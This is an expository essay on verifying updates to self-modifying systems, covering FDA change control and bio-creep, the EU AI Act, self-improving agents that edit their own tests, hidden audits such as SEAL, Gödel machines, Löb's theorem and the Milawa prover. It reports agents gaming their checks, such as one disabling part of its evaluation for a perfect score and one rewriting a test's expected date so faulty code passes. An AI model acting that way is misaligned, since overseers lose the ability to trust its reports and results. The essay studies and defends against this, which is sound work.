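The 300 patients were also the test group for the first version. Neither version was trained on their data, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the patients makes the study a comparison of two versions and not a new independent test. Reusing them once probably does little harm. But if IMVARIA tested many future versions on the same patients, it could end up selecting versions that happen to suit those 300. SGM draws fresh tasks for every attempt to avoid this problem.

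In an earlier study, three members of the team and two other researchers found that a Fibresolve model using scans and clinical data can also predict how likely patients are to die. Selling Fibresolve for that purpose would need a new submission even if the software didn't change, because a plan can't extend a device beyond its intended use.

### How small losses add up

The second version of Fibresolve had only one predecessor, so comparing it with the previous version was the same test as comparing it with the original. From the third version on, the two comparisons can give different results.

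Some drug trials aim to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first, a danger drug researchers call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) argue in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that the risk is greater for software because manufacturers can change it quickly and easily.

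They count an update as acceptable if it is not much worse on any measure and is better on at least one. Let $m_k(f)$ be the score of version $f$ on measure $k$, and $\epsilon_k$ the permitted loss. Version $f'$ is an acceptable replacement for $f$ if

$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \epsilon_k \text{ for every } k, \quad \text{and} \quad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \text{ for at least one } k.$$

Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the permitted loss is 5 points. The first update lowers sensitivity to 87.5% and raises specificity to 91.25%, which is acceptable. The second lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25, so both are 88.75%. This is also acceptable compared with the first update, but the device is now worse than the original on both measures. After 20 updates that alternate in this way, both are 77.5%. Among 1,000 people with the disease, the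 original device would miss 100 and the latest version would miss 225.

Comparing each update with the original would have stopped the decline at the second update, which is no better than the original on either measure. A fixed reference prevents small losses from accumulating because every new version must stay within the same 5-point margin.

#### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies, with 50 runs for each situation. In one situation, a manufacturer proposed updates that followed the pattern above. In another, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then repeatedly got worse for ten rounds and better for ten. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end. Specificity was almost the same.

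| Policy | Updates slowly get worse | Updates get better, then worse, in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Never change the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When the updates slowly got worse, comparing only with the latest version lost about seven points. Comparing only with the original prevented this but did badly in the other situation, where the proposed versions had become so much better than the original that even poor ones passed easily. That policy approved about 42 updates per run, many of which reversed earlier gains.

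The policy in the last row avoided both problems. It tests a proposed version against each approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. It also uses an error budget to limit the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds to 0.2. Each attempt's allowance returns to the budget once the attempt is old enough, so the policy doesn't have to keep getting stricter, as SGM does.

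A second version of this policy gives a manufacturer more allowance after each demonstrated improvement. Feng and colleagues considered rewarding every approval instead, but a manufacturer could then earn unlimited allowance by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions. In both situations in the table, the second version performed almost exactly like the policy in the last row.

The stricter tests delay good updates. When every proposed update was a large improvement, sensitivity over the whole run averaged 75.3% if updates were compared with every approved version, 77.1% if they were compared with only the latest, and 79.0% if the manufacturer could release everything. For a diagnostic device, such delays also mean missed cases.

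These results assume that the patients stay much the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated changing conditions, in which proposals that were worse on average looked better at certain times. In these simulations, the policy that compares each proposal with every approved version ended with a sensitivity of about 63%, against 77% for never changing the device. Its error limit failed because old data no longer predicted future performance. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses how to design policies for such conditions.

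#### The FDA's two comparisons

The FDA recommends comparing each version with both the original and the latest one. This would prevent the decline from 90% to 77.5%, but a device could still lose its improvements. Suppose updates raise sensitivity and specificity from 70% to 80%, and the plan uses Feng and colleagues' definition of an acceptable update. Fourteen more updates of the kind described above could then lower both measures to 71.25%, with each update passing both comparisons. If each update were compared with every approved version, the second of the fourteen would fail because it is worse than the 80% version on both measures.

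Whether this matters depends on what people expect from the device. It would still be slightly better than the version the FDA authorised, but doctors may have come to rely on the 80% version. A manufacturer could prevent such a decline by adding the best version so far to the comparisons in its plan.

American law also sets a fixed reference version for competitors. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. Under the U.S. Code, a company that chooses a predicate with a change control plan must compare its own device with the version from before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a decline in one company's product could lower the standard for its competitors' devices. A changed version can serve as the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

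### The European rule

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Before selling a high-risk AI system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

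When a system continues to learn after release, a change to it doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider settled the change by the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant.

The Act gives much less detail than the FDA about what such a description should contain, and it doesn't require a comparison with the original version. It also relies less on outside review. The FDA has to authorise every planned change to an American device. In Europe, an independent body assesses most medical devices that use AI, but providers of many other high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, carry out the assessment themselves. These providers can therefore write, approve and apply the plan with nobody else involved.

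An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review in July 2026. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

### Planned changes and open-ended rewriting

Such a plan suits foreseeable changes. An agent told to improve a program might replace an algorithm, reorganise the code or add a feature, and nobody could list these changes beforehand.

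The FDA insists on a short, specific list of changes because its reviewers have to conclude in advance that the device will remain safe and effective with every change on it. They can do so only if each change comes with a test that could reveal a failure. The agency expects most changes to a device's indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, to be too difficult to judge ahead of time. Retraining on more data is easier to judge because the device still does the same job, so the original tests still measure the right things.

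Feng and colleagues' policies are more permissive. Each update counts as an entirely new model, and its approval depends only on its performance, so the manufacturer can change anything about how the software works. This is defensible when a few measures capture nearly everything that matters, as sensitivity and specificity may for a diagnostic test. It is harder to defend for a billing system, where a rewrite could affect hundreds of behaviours that no performance measure covers.

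The date parser is simple enough that a plan could let an agent rewrite it in any way to make it faster, provided the new version gave the same answer as the original on all 100 million eight-digit inputs. The agent's parser would have failed this test on the input for 30 February. Editing the expected answer would have changed the plan, which requires a new submission under the FDA's system.

No comparable plan could cover an instruction to improve the whole billing system, because people would not know which properties to test until the agent had decided what to build. Someone would then have to review the larger changes one at a time, which change control plans are meant to avoid. As a compromise for medical devices, Feng and colleagues suggest approving routine updates automatically and having human experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years. An agent that makes hundreds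 of changes a day would need those analyses far more often.

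## When the system rewrites its own tests

A change control plan keeps the tests fixed while the device changes. Coding agents often can't work that way, because a new feature needs new tests and sometimes an old test is wrong. A ban on editing tests would therefore block useful work.

But when an agent changes the tests along with the code, a pass can mean that the code improved, that the test became easier, as when the agent made 2 March the correct answer for 30 February, or that the code and the test share a mistake. A shared mistake can happen without any attempt to cheat. For example, an agent that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year will write a parser that accepts 29 February 1900 and a test that expects it to.

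In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a version of a self-modifying agent that got a perfect score by disabling part of its own evaluation instead of solving the problem. They found such behaviour more often when the agents could see the checking code.

### Ten rounds of editing a game player and its tests

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an agent's results on its own tests can differ from its real performance. Language models wrote programs that play Atari games. Each run started with a weak program and a set of tests and lasted ten rounds. In every round, the model read the current program, the tests and their results, then submitted new versions of the program and tests. The model's self-score was roughly the share of its own tests that the program passed.

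A hidden evaluation measured how well the final program played over 30 complete games, and the model never saw the results. The evaluation also changed how the game responded, for example by sometimes repeating the program's previous action, so a program that relied on perfect timing would do badly.

Seven models each wrote programs to play five games. All 35 final programs had self-scores of at least 0.70, but 15 played worse than a program that acts at random. GPT-5.5's programs passed all their tests in all five games, yet its Pong program lost every point and its Seaquest program scored zero, while random play scores 68 in Seaquest.

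The count of 15 makes the results look somewhat worse than they are. Six of those programs lost at Pong by 21 points, and random play loses by 20.7. A weak program can also have a high pass rate, because a test may check only that the paddle moves towards the ball. But an acceptance rule depends on the pass rate falling when the program gets worse. In one long run on Breakout, the model found a good strategy, edited it away, then found another and damaged it. The program's real score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while its pass rate stayed near 100%.

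### Why stricter tests did not help

One remedy is to let the agent add or tighten tests but never weaken them. That rule would have blocked the edit to the 30 February test. Guo and colleagues tried it and several other safeguards on Breakout. The table gives average real scores over three runs. For comparison, random play scores 1.7 and a human player 30.5.

| Model | No safeguard | Only stricter tests | Own tests, with rollback | Hidden audit, scores revealed | Hidden audit |
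|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 12.7 | 35.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | Ran out of time | 17.5 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 15.2 |

Four of the six models did worse under a rule that allowed only stricter tests than they did with no safeguard. The differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so the results show that the rule didn't help, but not that it did harm.

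The rule controls how demanding the tests are but not which situations they cover. An agent can make the collection stricter by adding a hundred tests in which the game carries out every command, but none of them will show what happens when the game repeats an action. Similarly, a thousand new tests of ordinary dates would not show that a parser accepts 31 April. The rule also does not compare the new program with the old one, so the new program can pass every test and still have lost an ability that no test covers.

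Another rule required the new program to beat a trivial one on the agent's tests, to rule out tests that anything could pass. This rule did no better, averaging 6.1 across the six models, compared with 9.1 for no safeguard. Almost any program beats a trivial one, including a program much worse than the incumbent.

### What the agent's own evidence can show

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any acceptance rule that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of that evidence when the candidate is at least as good as the incumbent, and $P_-$ its distribution when the candidate is worse. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the rule rejects a good candidate, and $\beta$ the chance that it accepts a bad one.

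The rule accepts when the evidence falls in some set $E$, so $P_+(E) = 1 - \alpha$ and $P_-(E) = \beta$. The total variation distance, which Priami used to compare old and new AI workflows, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Therefore $P_+(E) - P_-(E)$ can't exceed it, and rearranging gives

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - TV(P_+, P_-).$$

If the distance is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8. A rule that wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates must accept at least 70% of bad ones. Tossing a coin gives a total of 1, so even the best rule would be only slightly better than chance.

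Suppose the company's system records only the number of tests passed, and the agent edits every failing test until it passes. Good and bad parsers both score "42 of 42", so the distance between their results is zero, and no rule based on that number can tell them apart better than chance. If the system also compares the old and new test files, the distance may be large.

The value of an agent's evidence therefore depends on the distance, which Guo and colleagues did not measure, so the bound doesn't show that the evidence is worthless. Evidence from outside the agent helps only if it increases the distance, so a hidden test that misses the same faults as the agent's tests would add nothing.

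### SEAL: a hidden audit

Their remedy, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), lets the agent keep writing tests and using them to find bugs, but those tests no longer decide which version replaces the incumbent. A separate program has the incumbent and the candidate play the same fixed set of hidden games, which differ from those in the agent's tests and in the final evaluation.

Let $b$ be the incumbent's average score in this audit and $c$ the candidate's. SEAL accepts the candidate if

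$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{min}, \rho |b|),$$

where $\delta_{min}$ is a minimum allowance for loss and $\rho$ is an allowance in proportion to the incumbent's score. If $\rho$ is 0.1, $\delta_{min}$ is 0.5 and the incumbent scores 14.2, the candidate needs at least 12.78.

When SEAL rejects a candidate, it restores both the previous program and the previous tests. If it restored only the program, tests written to suit the rejected version would remain and help guide the next candidate.

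The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted each change. Ten of these results can form at most 1,024 different sequences, so they give the agent little information for tuning its program to the hidden games. But SEAL uses the same games every time, so the agent could learn more about them over hundreds of rounds. The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids this by drawing fresh tasks for each attempt.

The allowance keeps small random differences from blocking harmless changes. But SEAL compares each candidate only with its immediate predecessor, so small losses can add up, as they did in Feng and colleagues' simulations. With a 10% allowance, ten accepted changes could reduce the audit score by 65%.

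### How much the hidden audit contributed

In the table, all six models did better with SEAL than with no safeguard. To test whether secrecy matters, Guo and colleagues revealed the audit scores to the agent after each rejection. Five models then did worse, and the sixth did equally well.

Revealing the scores lowered Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's result the most, from 35.1 to 12.7, but the three runs that produced the 35.1 were spread over 52 points, so chance may account for much of the drop. The average for the other five models fell from 18.8 to 15.9. These results agree with the finding about visible checking code in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but are weak evidence of how much secrecy helps.

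The comparison with "own tests, with rollback" is more important. Under this rule, the agent's own tests determine whether a change is accepted, and a rejection restores the old program and tests, as in SEAL. Any difference between the two should therefore come from SEAL's outside audit, which seems to matter a great deal. For the four models also used in a later experiment, the table's averages are 7.5 with no safeguard, 10.1 with the agent's own tests and 18.3 with SEAL.

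But the runs in the table did not all have the same number of proposed changes. The later experiment gave every rule the same number, and the averages were 7.7 without a safeguard, 13.9 with the agent's own tests and 15.4 with SEAL. The agent's own tests therefore provided about 80% of SEAL's gain, compared with about a quarter in the table. Without a safeguard, the final program scored 6.9 points less than the best one found during the run. The agent's own tests cut that loss to 0.5 points, and SEAL cut it to 0.4.

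So at equal numbers of proposals, most of the benefit came from being able to reject a change and go back. The hidden audit added 1.5 points, but this could be chance, since the experiment doesn't report variation between runs. Guo and colleagues conclude that some outside check is necessary, but their results support that conclusion less firmly than the 35 high self-scores suggest. Still, these models were not trying to get past the gate. An agent that edits each failing test to match its code, as the one with the date parser did, would always pass its own tests.

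The hidden audit also gave a misleading result in a long run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. SEAL accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, which scored between 5.7 and 8.0 in the audit, so the worse program stayed in place until the end. The audit plays a limited number of games, and a program can do unusually well in those. Playing more games would make such results rarer.

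In three other games, SEAL also did better than no safeguard in nine of twelve comparisons, tied in two and lost narrowly in one. All four models' programs still lost at Pong, because SEAL can only preserve a good strategy, not find one.

### Improving the tests without outside feedback

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against the view that agents need an outside signal. The system it describes works on one task at a time. An actor does the task and an evaluator checks the result, both using the same language model. A separate editor proposes changes to the actor's and evaluator's instructions and procedures, while the editor's own instructions and the task's requirements stay fixed.

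The evaluator inspects the result instead of relying on the actor's description of it. In one example, the actor had to prepare a budget workbook. The first evaluator looked only at labels and column headings. A revised one retrieved the expense and revenue figures needed to check the totals.

A proposed evaluator examines the same outputs as the current one. A reviewer with fixed instructions then compares their reports twice, once in each order, and the proposed evaluator replaces the current one only if its report wins both times. The system judges changes to the actor separately. It keeps a new actor only if it selects an output that the new actor has just produced.

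On 600 office tasks, a single attempt by the model succeeded 22.3% of the time, while the full system succeeded 37.0% of the time. A different method with access to the real scores reached 42.6%. The system rejected 89.3% of the changes that made the actor's output worse.

A version with a fixed evaluator reached 35.4%, so most of the gain did not depend on changing the evaluator. Better evidence for the revised evaluators comes from an experiment in which they and the original evaluator chose from the same six outputs for each task. The revised evaluators' choices passed 4.6 percentage points more often, and since both had the same outputs to choose from, the difference must come from better checking.

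These results show that an agent's own evidence can be informative when its evaluator inspects real files and data. But each run lasted only three rounds, and the system started afresh with every task, so the experiment couldn't reveal the kind of drift that Guo and colleagues observed over ten rounds. The actor, evaluator and reviewer can also make the same error. In one task, the evaluator treated a file's timestamp as a business date and chose an output that failed.

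### Harder problems with the same judge

In some systems, the problems change but the way of judging answers stays the same. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built agents that rewrite their own methods for proving theorems. Lean checks whether each proof is correct, and it runs in a part of the system that the agents can't edit.

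The agents practise on 76 theorems at three levels of difficulty. After each generation of agents, the system can remove up to six theorems that every agent in that generation proved. It replaces each with another from the same level, or with one from the next level if the best agent has proved at least 70% of the theorems at the current level. The agents' results affect which theorems are chosen, but the agents can't write the theorems or decide what counts as a proof.

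A score of 40% on the new set doesn't mean the same as 40% on the old one. The system therefore runs the best agent again on the new set and adjusts the scale:

$$k_{new} = k_{old} \times \frac{\text{share proved on the old set}}{\text{share proved on the new set}}.$$

If the agent proved 30 of the old theorems and proves 25 of the new ones, the system multiplies all later scores by a further 1.2. Over 15 generations, the multiplier grew from 1 to 3.17.

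This adjustment relies on a single agent, and its errors carry over into every later generation. The agent's score on the old set is also likely to be slightly too high, because the system picked that agent for having the highest score. Rerunning the agent on both sets would remove some of this bias.

Li and colleagues based their main comparison on 244 separate theorems that never changed, rather than on the adjusted scores. The original agent proved 12.7% of them. The best agent from a run with changing problems proved 45.1%, and the best from a run with fixed problems proved 32.0%. They made only one run of each kind, and they tested nine agents from the changing-problem run but only two from the fixed-problem run, which gave the changing-problem run more chances to produce a high score. The result suggests that harder problems help, but it doesn't establish how much.

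### A new judge, chosen with fixed examples

A mathematical proof has a definite standard of correctness, but a scientific paper or a code review doesn't. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore improves both the agents that produce work, such as papers or code, and, at the same time, the reviewers that score it.

Each reviewer stays in use for a set period. The system then compares it with challengers on a fixed collection of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. A challenger replaces it only if it scores higher. To limit the effect of luck, the system uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, which is higher when the same success rate comes from more examples. A reviewer that is right on 9 of 10 examples counts as about 64% accurate, and one that is right on 45 of 50 counts as about 80%.

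When a new reviewer takes over, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. The new reviewer rescores earlier work only if the search returns to it.

Reviewers are worth replacing because a fixed reviewer can stop distinguishing good versions of the writing agent from better ones. In one run, a reviewer that never changed ended up accepting all 75 papers that the agent produced for validation.

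Winning on fixed examples doesn't make a reviewer good. In an experiment on software tasks, Iacob and colleagues could check the reviewers' verdicts because the system also ran each task's tests. The first six reviewers in their table, each of which had only needed to beat the one before it, accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed those tests. The last reviewer was much stricter with both failing and correct patches. On patches that it and earlier reviewers had both judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones and 47% of the correct ones, compared with 85% and 89% for the earlier reviewers.

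The coding agent from this experiment solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), two more than an agent from a search without a changing reviewer (75.0%). The experiment's search found the winning agent while its reviewers were still accepting nearly everything, so their verdicts probably contributed little. Iacob and colleagues suggest that the agent did better because most of the accepted edits improved code it shared with the reviewer.

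For papers, Iacob and colleagues added a test that gave a new reviewer credit for rejecting AI-written papers its predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, though its accuracy on the human papers fell from 84% to 80%. But nobody had established that the AI-written papers were bad, so the reviewer may partly have learned to recognise a style. They acknowledge that weak or biased examples can let the judges drift.

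### How to check a changed test

These studies suggest four checks for a change that includes both code and tests. The acceptance system needs its own copies of the old code and old tests, which the agent can't edit.

It helps to run the old code on the new tests. The old date parser passes 41 of the 42 edited tests and fails the one for 30 February. A failure like this means the new test has either exposed an old bug or changed what counts as correct. If the old code passes every new test, those tests provide no evidence that the new code is better.

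The new parser also passes 41 of the 42 old tests, failing the original test for 30 February. Each parser fails the other's version of that test, so the two versions contradict each other. A program can detect the contradiction, but someone with authority over the requirement has to decide which version is right.

**The new tests should be run on known-bad code.** The project keeps some deliberately faulty parsers, including one that turns 30 February into 2 March. The old tests reject it, but the edited tests accept it, so they can no longer detect that fault. Antahkarana's broken models are based on the same idea. Versions that failed in earlier rounds can also be used as bad code. The agent should not choose the faulty versions, because it could pick ones that are easy to detect.

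A system that rewrites its own tests needs a check from outside. For the parser, this could be a comparison with a calendar library that the agent didn't write. For a game player, it could be a hidden audit.

The experimental support for these checks is uneven:

| Check | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Old code on new tests | Li and colleagues use it to adjust scores, but did not compare results with and without it |
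| New code on old tests | Indirect. Tayebati and colleagues' replays of old cases rejected 211 rules that fixed one problem and damaged something else |
| Known-bad code on new tests | Mixed. Failing patches exposed lenient reviewers in Iacob and colleagues' experiment, but requiring a program to beat a trivial one did not help in Guo and colleagues' |
| Outside signal | Direct. SEAL beat no safeguard for all six models on Breakout, but at equal numbers of proposals it added only 1.5 points to what the agent's own tests achieved |

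Nobody has tested all four together. The first three take little work for a program with fast tests. They would have caught the edit to the 30 February test, but not the agent that treats 1900 as a leap year.

Suppose that agent adds its test for 29 February 1900, and no earlier test mentions the date. The new parser passes all the old tests, and the old parser fails the new test. The faulty parsers still fail because the agent did not change the other tests. A genuine bug fix would produce the same results, so a correct calendar is needed to show that this change introduced a bug.

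## When the system replaces its own proof checker or acceptance rule

A calendar library or a hidden audit can serve as a check on an agent's tests because the agent can't change it. A system that can rewrite any part of itself may have nothing fixed to rely on. It could replace the program that checks its proofs, or the rule that decides which changes it keeps. Such a replacement may be useful, for example if a new checker does the same job in a tenth of the time. But the old checker has to accept the new one, which then checks every later change.

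### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with a program for acting in the world, which can be mediocre, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function $u$, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

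The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof of this target theorem:

$$u(\text{switch to the replacement at time } t) > u(\text{keep the current program at time } t).$$

The theorem specifies a time because the machine keeps running while it searches. When the searcher finds a proof, the machine checks that it can still switch by time $t$, waits until then and hands control to the replacement. The replacement may overwrite or even delete the proof searcher, but it can't change the parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the inputs.

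Schmidhuber argues that one such proof also covers later rewrites, because $u$ includes everything until the end of the machine's life. The value of switching therefore includes the effects of any rewrites the new version goes on to make, and the value of not switching includes the effects of any better replacement the current searcher would have found by continuing. The proof can succeed only if switching now is better than waiting. In Pu and colleagues' terms, a single theorem would support the update-level, successor-level and meta-improvement claims.

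Self-modifying agents built in practice have much weaker evidence. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues) observes that coding agents which edit their own code usually favour the versions with the highest benchmark scores. This assumes that high-scoring versions also produce good successors, but the paper found that a version's score often doesn't match the quality of its successors. The Statistical Gödel Machine tests each change properly, but only for its effect on the current score.

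Schmidhuber also gives a version of the target theorem with $\ge$ in place of $>$. The machine then accepts any change it can prove does no harm, so the proof certifies preservation, but only of the total $u$. A rewrite that lost one ability and gained a more valuable one would still pass.

A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose usefulness it can't prove. Its conclusions are also reliable only if its axioms are true. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction, but consistent axioms can be false. If they describe a one-terabyte disk as holding two terabytes, the machine could prove that a rewrite is useful and then run out of space.

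A deeper difficulty arises when the replacement will itself act on proofs. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the benefit of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But if the speedup only helps the machine find later rewrites sooner, the proof also needs the premise that rewrites the machine later proves useful will in fact be useful.

### Löb's theorem

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes this difficulty. An agent "tiles" if it builds successors that keep its goals and in turn build successors that do the same, like identical tiles covering a floor.

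Let $T$ be a theory (a set of axioms and rules of inference) that includes ordinary arithmetic. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". An agent called the parent takes an action only after $T$ proves the action is safe. The parent wants to hand control to a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster.

1. The successor takes an action $b$ exactly when $T$ proves that $b$ is safe, so $Does(b) \Leftrightarrow \Box Safe(b)$.
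2. Before handing over, the parent wants $T$ to prove that the successor will take only safe actions, so for every $b$ it needs $Does(b) \Rightarrow Safe(b)$.
3. Putting the first statement into the second gives $\Box Safe(b) \Rightarrow Safe(b)$. In words, if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe, then $b$ is safe.

This looks like something the parent already believes, since it has been acting on $T$'s proofs all along. But the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

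$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

Suppose the successor might delete the customer database. $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves that deleting the database is safe, then it is safe" only if $T$ also proves that deleting the database is safe. The parent needs such a statement for every action the successor might take, so $T$ would have to prove all of those actions safe. Its proofs would then be useless for telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

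Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$, and let $T'$ be $T$ with the added axiom "$\varphi$ is false".

- $T'$ proves that $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, because otherwise $\varphi$ would be true.
- If $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, then adding "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ causes no contradiction. $T'$ can follow this argument too, so $T'$ proves that $T'$ is consistent.
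- By Gödel's result, $T'$ must then be inconsistent.
- Adding "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ therefore does lead to a contradiction, which means that $T$ proves $\varphi$.

Despite this obstacle, the successor may still be safe, and the parent can still approve a particular update if it finds a proof that installing it is safe. But it can't approve the successor's future decisions in general, before anyone knows what they are. If the successor could use only proofs up to a fixed length, the parent could in principle prove the implication in $T$ by going through every such proof, but it would then have done the successor's work in advance.

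### What it costs to get around the obstacle

One reply is to have each successor reason in a weaker theory than its parent. Let $T_0$ be an ordinary theory, and let $T_1$ be $T_0$ with the added axiom that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. $T_2$ adds the same axiom about $T_1$, and so on. A parent that reasons in $T_{10}$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T_9$. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because no theory in the series has to prove its own soundness.

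However, each replacement uses up a level. After ten, the agent reasons in $T_0$ and can't approve another successor this way. Starting at $T_{1000}$ only delays this, and a system that replaced its proof checker every day would reach $T_0$ in under three years. Each successor also reasons in a weaker theory than its parent, so it may be unable to prove the safety of some actions that its parent could have approved.

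In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related idea in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. They built a model of the logic, a mathematical structure in which all its axioms hold, inside the logic itself. Anything the logic proves is true in that model. They then showed how to ensure that a statement means the same inside the model as outside it, so that a proof of "$\varphi$ is provable" leads to $\varphi$.

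To do this, they had to assume an extra axiom, that an extremely large set exists. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), a survey, explains that Gödel's work gives logicians reason to expect that nobody can build such a model without strengthening the system. The theory used for approval is therefore again stronger than the theory being approved. To support a series of replacements without the theory getting weaker each time, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of such sets. Many mathematicians would accept these assumptions, but a program can't check them, so they become part of the trusted base.

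John Harrison faced the same choice when he used the proof assistant HOL Light to study a model of its own code. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) reports that Harrison could prove the full system consistent only by assuming an additional axiom about sets. Without that axiom, he could prove consistency only for a version that lacked the axiom of infinity.

A third reply drops the requirement of proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch basic results in which expected-utility maximisers keep their properties over time. These results concern idealised agents and don't yet provide a certificate that a checker could test when a real program changes.

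### Milawa, a theorem prover that replaced its own checker

Despite Löb's theorem, a theorem prover called Milawa has replaced its own proof checker ten times in a row, with a proof each time. Jared Davis wrote Milawa for his doctorate at the University of Texas.

Milawa's first checker, Level 1, accepts only the most primitive steps of logic. Its code is about 800 lines long, short enough for people to read and judge. But proofs made of such small steps become enormous. For example, to get from "$A$ or $B$" to "$B$ or $A$", a proof first states "not $A$, or $A$", which is always true. It then applies a rule called Cut, which combines "$A$ or $B$" with "not $A$, or $C$" to give "$B$ or $C$". With $A$ in place of $C$, the result is "$B$ or $A$". Regrouping "($A$ or $B$) or $C$" as "$A$ or ($B$ or $C$)" takes eight Level 1 steps.

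Level 2 accepts each of these as a single step. Later levels add larger steps, such as splitting a problem into cases or rewriting a formula with theorems proved earlier. At Level 11, one step can run a whole sequence of automatic proof methods.

Milawa has a command, "switch", that replaces the current checker with a new one. It works only if the user has already proved a statement called the fidelity claim. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, give a version that amounts to

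$$\forall x.\; new(x) \Rightarrow \exists p.\; \big(level1(p) \wedge conclusion(p) = conclusion(x)\big).$$

Here $new(x)$ means that the new checker accepts $x$ as a proof, and $level1(p)$ means that the Level 1 checker accepts $p$. In words, whenever the new checker accepts a proof of some formula, a Level 1 proof of the same formula exists.

To prove this for Level 2, Davis wrote a function for each new kind of step that translates it into Level 1 steps. He then proved that the function's output is always a valid Level 1 proof with the right conclusion. Once the old checker has accepted this argument, nobody needs to run the function, and the speed of the higher levels depends on not running it. Moore explains in *Milawa* that the detailed proof doesn't have to be generated because Davis proved that it exists.

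#### Why there are eleven levels

Davis wanted to go straight from Level 1 to the full theorem prover, but the Level 1 proof of its fidelity would have been too large for any available computer. With intermediate levels, Level 1 checks the proof about Level 2, Level 2 checks the proof about Level 3, and so on. Davis used the finished prover to find these proofs, without trusting it, then translated each into a form the level below could check.

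Although each level approves the next, every fidelity claim refers to Level 1. This prevents the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues found when they compared each medical algorithm only with its latest predecessor. Level 11 may differ greatly from Level 2, but it can't accept anything without a Level 1 proof.

Like the theorem about Axon's checker, the fidelity claim limits only what the new checker accepts, so a checker that rejected everything would satisfy it. Davis designed each level to accept more kinds of step, but the switch command doesn't require this.

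#### From the logic to the machine code

The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the computer runs a program, so Milawa is designed to keep the two consistent. Its kernel contains the Level 1 checker and the code that handles commands. When a user defines a function in the logic, the kernel gives the same definition to the programming language Lisp. The kernel also prevents users from redefining its own functions. Otherwise, someone could prove the fidelity of one checker and run a different one.

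The program also depends on the software that executes it. *Developments in Formal Proofs* describes such a hazard in HOL Light, whose programming language let code alter existing text. A program could therefore have changed a theorem to state something HOL Light had not proved.

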